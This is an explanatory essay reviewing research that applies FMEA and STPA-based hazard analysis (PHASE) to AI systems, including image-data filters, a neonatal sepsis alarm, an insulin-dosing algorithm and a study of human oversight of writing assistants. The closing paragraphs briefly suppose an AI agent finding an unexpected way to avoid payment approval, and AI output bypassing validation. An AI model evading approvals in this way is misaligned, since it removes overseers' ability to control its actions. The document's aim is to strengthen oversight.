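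The FMEA came close to the same problem, since it lists the lack of a requirement as the cause of having no filter, but only as a cause with a score of 4. In STPA, giving the requirement is an action that belongs to a particular team, so the analyst can ask why that team might be late. The paper gives a possible reason for a different UCA, in which the product team sets the wrong limits on what the model can generate: the product team never sees the results from the image filter, which the responsible ML team designs. Sharing those results would be an obvious remedy and would not require changing the model.

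The analysts proposed the late requirement as a possibility and did not observe it at a company. They also drew the control structure themselves, as one plausible arrangement. The developers they interviewed had described lawyers as a separate group that sets privacy and copyright requirements, but the diagram assigns legal questions to the responsible ML team. At a company where the lawyers are late, an analyst using this diagram could blame the wrong people.

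### What each method found

| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | UCAs (STPA) | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | The non-English filter removes new English words | The responsible ML team gives its requirements too late |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | A new prompt filter is not ready for the launch |
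| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 | An artist cannot enter prompts in their own language | The filmmaker gives up after the first few prompts disappoint |

The authors judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in the first FMEA had clear social or ethical implications. The other ten concerned matters such as image quality. For the other two FMEAs, they wrote only that "some" or "a few" of the failures posed such risks directly.

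The two lists add up to 94 entries, but the paper gives the total as "50+", presumably because many failure modes and UCAs describe the same problem. The totals are a poor measure of success because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the process. Six filters with about four ways to fail each give roughly 22 failure modes, and an analyst who divided the process into twelve steps would have found more.

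The kinds of problems each method found are more informative than the totals. Both identified filters that were too weak or too strict. FMEA covered the technical steps in more detail, while STPA also identified problems with timing and communication between people, which companies rarely make public.

The difference is clearest in the filmmaker's case. The FMEA covered entering a prompt, generating images and choosing among them. The STPA also included the client, who might give unclear or late instructions, and the viewers, whom the video might mislead. One FMEA entry describes an artist choosing an image that could harm an audience, but it lists the effect as the artist's dissatisfaction with the images. The researchers left out the effect on the audience even though they knew that interview participants had complained that FMEA has no step for identifying whom a failure affects.

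Rismani and her co-authors suggest that the people who run a process should do its FMEA, while STPA needs someone with a view across several teams. They would start with STPA, because relations between teams are often harder to change than a single component. The advice is reasonable, but the study doesn't cleanly compare the two methods, because the same person led both analyses of each scope using the same material. An idea from one could easily carry over into the other.

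### Filtering out new English words

The filter for text in other languages might also remove English words that are recent or that only certain social groups use. A model trained on the remaining data would not learn those words, and artists from those groups would find the tool less useful. Rismani and colleagues note that new words often come from historically marginalised groups. They present this possible failure as a new finding and say it had received little public discussion in connection with text-to-image tools.

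Researchers had already documented the underlying problem in text. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), a widely used language identification program marked 13.2% of tweets in language associated with African Americans as not English, compared with 7.6% for language associated with white Americans. Nearly all of the rejected tweets that the researchers checked were in English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that the same program classified two African-American English messages as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The FMEA therefore identified a known problem in a new setting. This is still useful because a team building an image generator might not read research on tweets.

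Later evidence makes the prediction more plausible. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for the text used to train language models. Thirteen of them, including language filters, were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter for captioned images that keeps an image only if a model rates the caption as a match. The filter removed data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data related to Western countries. This kind of filter is fifth on Parti's list and separate from the language filter, so the study supports the general concern about over-filtering more than the specific prediction about new words. None of these studies traced the effect of filtering to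 an artist's failed prompt.

### Whether the methods deserve the credit

Rismani and her coauthors conclude that unmodified safety methods can uncover social and ethical risks. They found such risks while using the methods, but the methods may not have been the reason. The analyses also drew on the artists' discussion of a taxonomy of social harms in their second session and on the team's review of the literature on harms from image generators. Researchers who specialise in AI ethics might have produced much the same list by brainstorming from the same notes.

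The study had no comparison that could rule this out. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same notes and the same 10 to 12 hours, have only one team use FMEA or STPA, and ask outsiders to judge the results without knowing which team produced them. In this study, the authors carried out the analyses and decided which findings were social or ethical and which were new.

They acknowledge much of this, calling the work a proof of concept and noting that, although four of them had used the methods in training or industry, none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The published record also has gaps that would make it hard for other researchers to check or repeat the full analysis. The appendix repeats eight UCAs from the second scope where it should list the 22 for data preparation. The filmmaker's UCAs are marked against four hazards, but the text defines only three.

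Rismani and her co-authors compared their findings with existing literature, but they acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not happened yet are hard to validate. This comparison can show that a prediction is plausible, but it cannot reveal what the analysts missed.

Hospitals keep records of incidents, so Shebl and colleagues could check for failures that FMEA had missed. Two teams of hospital staff had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared their lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The numbers are small, and staff do not report every incident, but the teams overlooked this failure even though they knew their own wards and were studying a routine procedure. Shebl and colleagues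 advise hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone when they set safety priorities, and a company using it on a new image generator would have even more reason to be careful.

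## Adapting STPA to AI systems

The text-to-image study used STPA in its original form. In *From Silos to Systems*, which has been revised since October 2024, Rismani and colleagues examine what analysts need to change when they apply the method to AI. They present PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for carrying out STPA's four steps on machine learning. Rismani's co-author Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, had argued in 2022 for applying system safety to AI.

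Besides the text-to-image tool, Rismani led analyses of an alarm for infections in premature babies and an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and noted where she had to reinterpret the method. She divided each of the three cases into three parts and drew a control structure for each part. PHASE came out of these cases, so they cannot test how well it works on a new system.

### The four steps in a sepsis alarm

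A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that premature infants can develop after their first week. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests tend to confirm the infection late. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm an infant who doesn't need them. When Rismani analysed the model, it was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions but clinicians did not act on them. She worked from published articles and conversations with two of the people who helped build it.

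In the first step, engineers usually list death, injury and damage to property or the environment as losses. PHASE adds performance-related losses, such as wasted time, and sociotechnical ones, such as lost privacy. For the alarm, the losses include an infant's life or health, clinicians' time, the physician's reputation and the patient's privacy. Under the guideline, analysts check their list against the taxonomy of harms by Shelby and colleagues and against the law, and aim for four to six losses. With this check, analysts would probably have noticed that privacy was missing from the text-to-image analysis, which still has its original six losses in the PHASE supplement.

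Analysts also decide in this step where the system begins and ends. In PHASE, they draw the boundary around a process of development or use, because developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what a model learns. For the alarm, Rismani drew boundaries around three processes: preparing the data, developing the model and using it on the ward. One hazard in preparing the data is that they reflect doctors' suspicions. If doctors order more tests once they suspect sepsis, the model may learn to treat those orders as a sign of it. It would then look accurate on old records but give no warning until doctors already suspected sepsis.

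The second step, drawing the control structure, has to allow for components that change roles, because identical alarm software could have different roles in two hospitals. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, they control the treatment and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm belongs above them in the diagram because it constrains what they do.

The third step, finding unsafe control actions, needed the least modification, although in AI systems whether an action is unsafe depends more often on its social setting. Rismani found 12 unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the alarm. For example, a physician might order a blood test too late, or the system might raise so many alarms that staff stop responding.

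In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, and PHASE adds a class in which a system's capabilities change after deployment but its safeguards do not. If the hospital retrained the model and it began to sound the alarm less often, physicians who had learned to find silence reassuring would not know that silence now meant something different. Rismani and her co-authors call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong, because updates change ordinary software too and safety engineers have long studied how systems gradually become unsafe. The class is still a useful reminder, since a team that analyses a model only once, before launch, could easily miss the problem.

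### Tracing a misdiagnosis

Suppose a physician misreads the alarm, or trusts it too much, and an infant gets the wrong treatment. An auditor who tested only the model might correctly find that it was acceptably accurate and worked equally well for different groups. But the harm came from the physician using an imperfect alarm without knowing how imperfect it was.

With PHASE, the analyst follows the control structure back from the misdiagnosis to its possible origins:

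| Origin | What went wrong | What the analyst finds in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data lacked a condition that occurs on this ward | No feedback between the data team and the model team |
| Model | Training left the model poor at recognising some cases | A faulty rule for deciding when to sound the alarm |
| Use | The physician did not understand the alarm | A mistaken belief about how the system behaves |

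More than one of these can be true at once, and different people could fix each problem. The diagram only shows the hospital where to look. To find out what happened, the hospital would need records of the training data, the alarms and the physician's decisions. Rismani left nurses and parents out of the diagram to keep it simple, but noted that they would probably be involved. If a nurse responds to an alarm first, the cause of a delay could be missing from the diagram.

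### An algorithm that acts without a human

In the insulin case, the algorithm controls the patient's doses without going through a clinician. It sets the dose and the time, a pump delivers the insulin, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level back to the algorithm. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Rismani and two specialists in reinforcement learning met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to analyse this design, which is still at the research stage.

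Their analysis of the device in operation produced 17 unsafe control actions, all of which led to too much or too little insulin. None directly concerned a social or ethical risk. Yet researchers had developed the algorithm in response to a social problem. Clinical trials often leave out people with other illnesses and people from minority populations, so the standard dose may suit them less well. The analysts found this problem only when they examined how developers design the algorithm, because a narrow training simulation could leave out the same patients.

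### The COMPAS example and the student pilot

To teach the method, the guideline uses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant in an American court will reoffend. The four losses are the reputation of Northpointe (the company behind it), justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. In one unsafe control action, the judge enters incorrect information. The guideline gives two possible reasons: the judge may misunderstand what data COMPAS needs, or the software may show a score without commenting on the quality of the data. A simple fix for the second problem would be to check the entries before displaying a score.

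Court or probation staff usually complete the COMPAS questionnaire, and the judge receives the result. A warning on the judge's screen would come too late to help the staff enter the answers, and the judge might never see a warning shown only to the staff. An analyst would have to find out how a particular court works before recommending either warning.

Rismani and her co-authors tried an early version of PHASE with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and introduced it at workshops, including one at Stanford. They say these pilots gave them feedback for improving the guideline, but they give no figures for what the students found. Such feedback can show whether the instructions are clear, but not whether PHASE helps people find hazards.

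### What ethics measures test

Control depends on feedback, and AI developers get much of that feedback from measurements. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani and colleagues sorted ethics measures from 257 computing papers by type of harm. They also recorded which part of an AI system each measure tests, which hazard it might signal, and whether its source paper gave a criterion for telling an acceptable result from a hazardous one.

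| Part of the system | Share of measures that test it |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures test several parts. Few measures covered a whole system, and most of those measured its use of energy or other resources. Nearly half of the measures were about fairness. Only 27% came with an explicit criterion. Only a few papers, all on environmental harm, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring, which a company would need to notice capabilities that change after deployment.

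For the sepsis alarm, a hospital could choose among many published ways to test the model's accuracy across groups. To detect overtrust, it could record how often physicians follow the alarm, and some papers in the collection measure how often people accept an AI system's suggestions. But if physicians follow 90% of alarms, they may be trusting the alarm too much, or it may usually be right. The hospital cannot tell which without knowing how often the alarm is wrong.

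The papers all date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages do not show how companies test the latest general-purpose models. The review also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed. Part of the imbalance may arise because researchers can test a model without access to its users. The team has published its records so that others can find suitable measures or check the classifications. According to Mila, the dataset contains 12,067 data points.

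### Does explaining a system improve oversight?

In PHASE, a user's mistaken belief about an AI system can cause harm. An obvious remedy is to explain the system better, and Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who were largely unfamiliar with AI writing assistants.

Twenty-four participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other 24 watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions, and they expected the people who had learned how the system worked to accept fewer mistakes.

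| Result | How to use it | Also how it works | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the system, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Flawed suggestions as a share of those accepted | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 1,000 words | 6 | 11 | 0.015 |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.022 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect. The longer video improved people's understanding, but those who watched it accepted more flawed suggestions and had more errors in their finished letters. In a letter of about 300 words, the requested length, they accepted roughly three flawed suggestions, compared with two in the other group. Both groups were still selective, since people choosing at random would have accepted a flawed suggestion about 40% of the time.

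Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, but they present this only as one interpretation. There are several reasons for caution:

- In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who knew only how to use the system, and 11% for those who also knew how it worked.
- Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, the p-value for flawed suggestions per word rose from 0.015 to 0.073.
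- The longer video may have tired people. More of those who watched it wrongly answered that the assistant did not rely on AI, and the researchers suspect that the length of the video contributed.
- The researchers made no correction for testing several outcomes in their analysis of flawed suggestions. The difference in ease of use did not meet the stricter threshold they had set for survey answers.

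The experiment does not establish that explanations weaken oversight, but it gives hospitals reason to test their training before relying on it. Staff could score well on a quiz about the alarm and still follow the alarm when it is wrong. Rismani and her co-authors recommend interface features that show how good a suggestion is or encourage people to reflect. The study did not compare interfaces, so this advice still needs testing.

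### The case for system safety

Rismani shares Leveson's view of safety as a property of the whole system, and argues that tracing a harm through a control structure makes it clearer who is responsible for preventing it. In the text-to-image case, for example, the data scientists send no feedback to the responsible AI analyst who sets requirements for the training data, so the analyst can't tell whether the data met them. The PHASE paper suggests that the company may need a step in which someone approves the data. It also proposes that standards bodies set out good practice for hazard analysis, which regulators could then require for some products.

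Others have reached similar conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites Dobbe in arguing that even well-run model evaluations are not enough on their own, and adds that the necessary expertise is often found outside AI companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that safety practices for the most advanced general-purpose systems often conflict with established risk management.

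In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticises how AI developers use her field's terms. They often judge safety by whether a model follows human intentions or values. In safety engineering, a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be unsafe. She proposes that AI developers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, as developers of self-driving cars do. PHASE has a similar requirement. Rismani and her co-authors found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for the image tool, so they analysed the making of one client's video instead.

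### Objections

Two analysts could apply PHASE to the same system and get different results, because each chooses the losses, the boundaries and the people in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. That would catch one analyst's oversight but not an assumption they all share. The researchers do not test how closely two teams would agree, but PHASE does require analysts to write down their choices, so a reader can see what they left out.

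The ethicist's warning in the interviews that control diagrams oversimplify social relations also applies to PHASE. If a respected senior doctor distrusts the sepsis alarm, junior doctors may ignore it without being told to. PHASE lets analysts draw a sideways arrow for information that colleagues share, but it does not count this as a control action, so analysts would not examine it in the third step. The paper acknowledges that the method captures social influence and joint decisions poorly. Analysts would also need to interview or observe the staff.

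PHASE also takes time. According to the guideline, analysts can usually find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. The sepsis case has 33 such actions, which would mean 66 to 165 scenarios. Like standard STPA, PHASE does not rank them, and it leaves safety requirements for later. Templates and a worked example make the method easier to learn, but Rismani and her co-authors concede that companies without incentives to use it probably won't.

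*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to support hazard analysis. This could greatly reduce the time spent drafting lists, but people would still have to find out who makes which decisions in the company, and someone with authority would have to act on the results.

Some practitioners have thought STPA worth using without PHASE. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, presented STPA as a method for software built on language models. A session at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) applied STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to an AI system that supports human decisions. The unsafe actions it covered included letting AI output bypass validation. These talks are evidence of interest outside Rismani's group, but neither is a controlled comparison with other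 methods.

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions such as browsing websites or editing files, are harder to analyze. They are now widely used, but none of the three PHASE cases involves one. Although the insulin algorithm acts by itself, it can choose only a dose and a time. An agent with a web browser has no short list of control actions for analysts to go through.

Rismani co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) with 21 others, led by Alan Chan. The paper identifies four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: its designers specify less of how it should reach its goal, it affects the world more directly, it pursues goals, and it plans over longer periods. The first makes it hard to write a complete list of actions.

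The PHASE paper replies that analysts can still map what people do and do not control. This seems right for permissions, since a company can list the accounts an agent may use, the payments that need approval and the people who can stop the agent, without predicting everything it might try. The map would probably be better at revealing that nobody has to approve a payment than at predicting an unexpected way for the agent to avoid approval.
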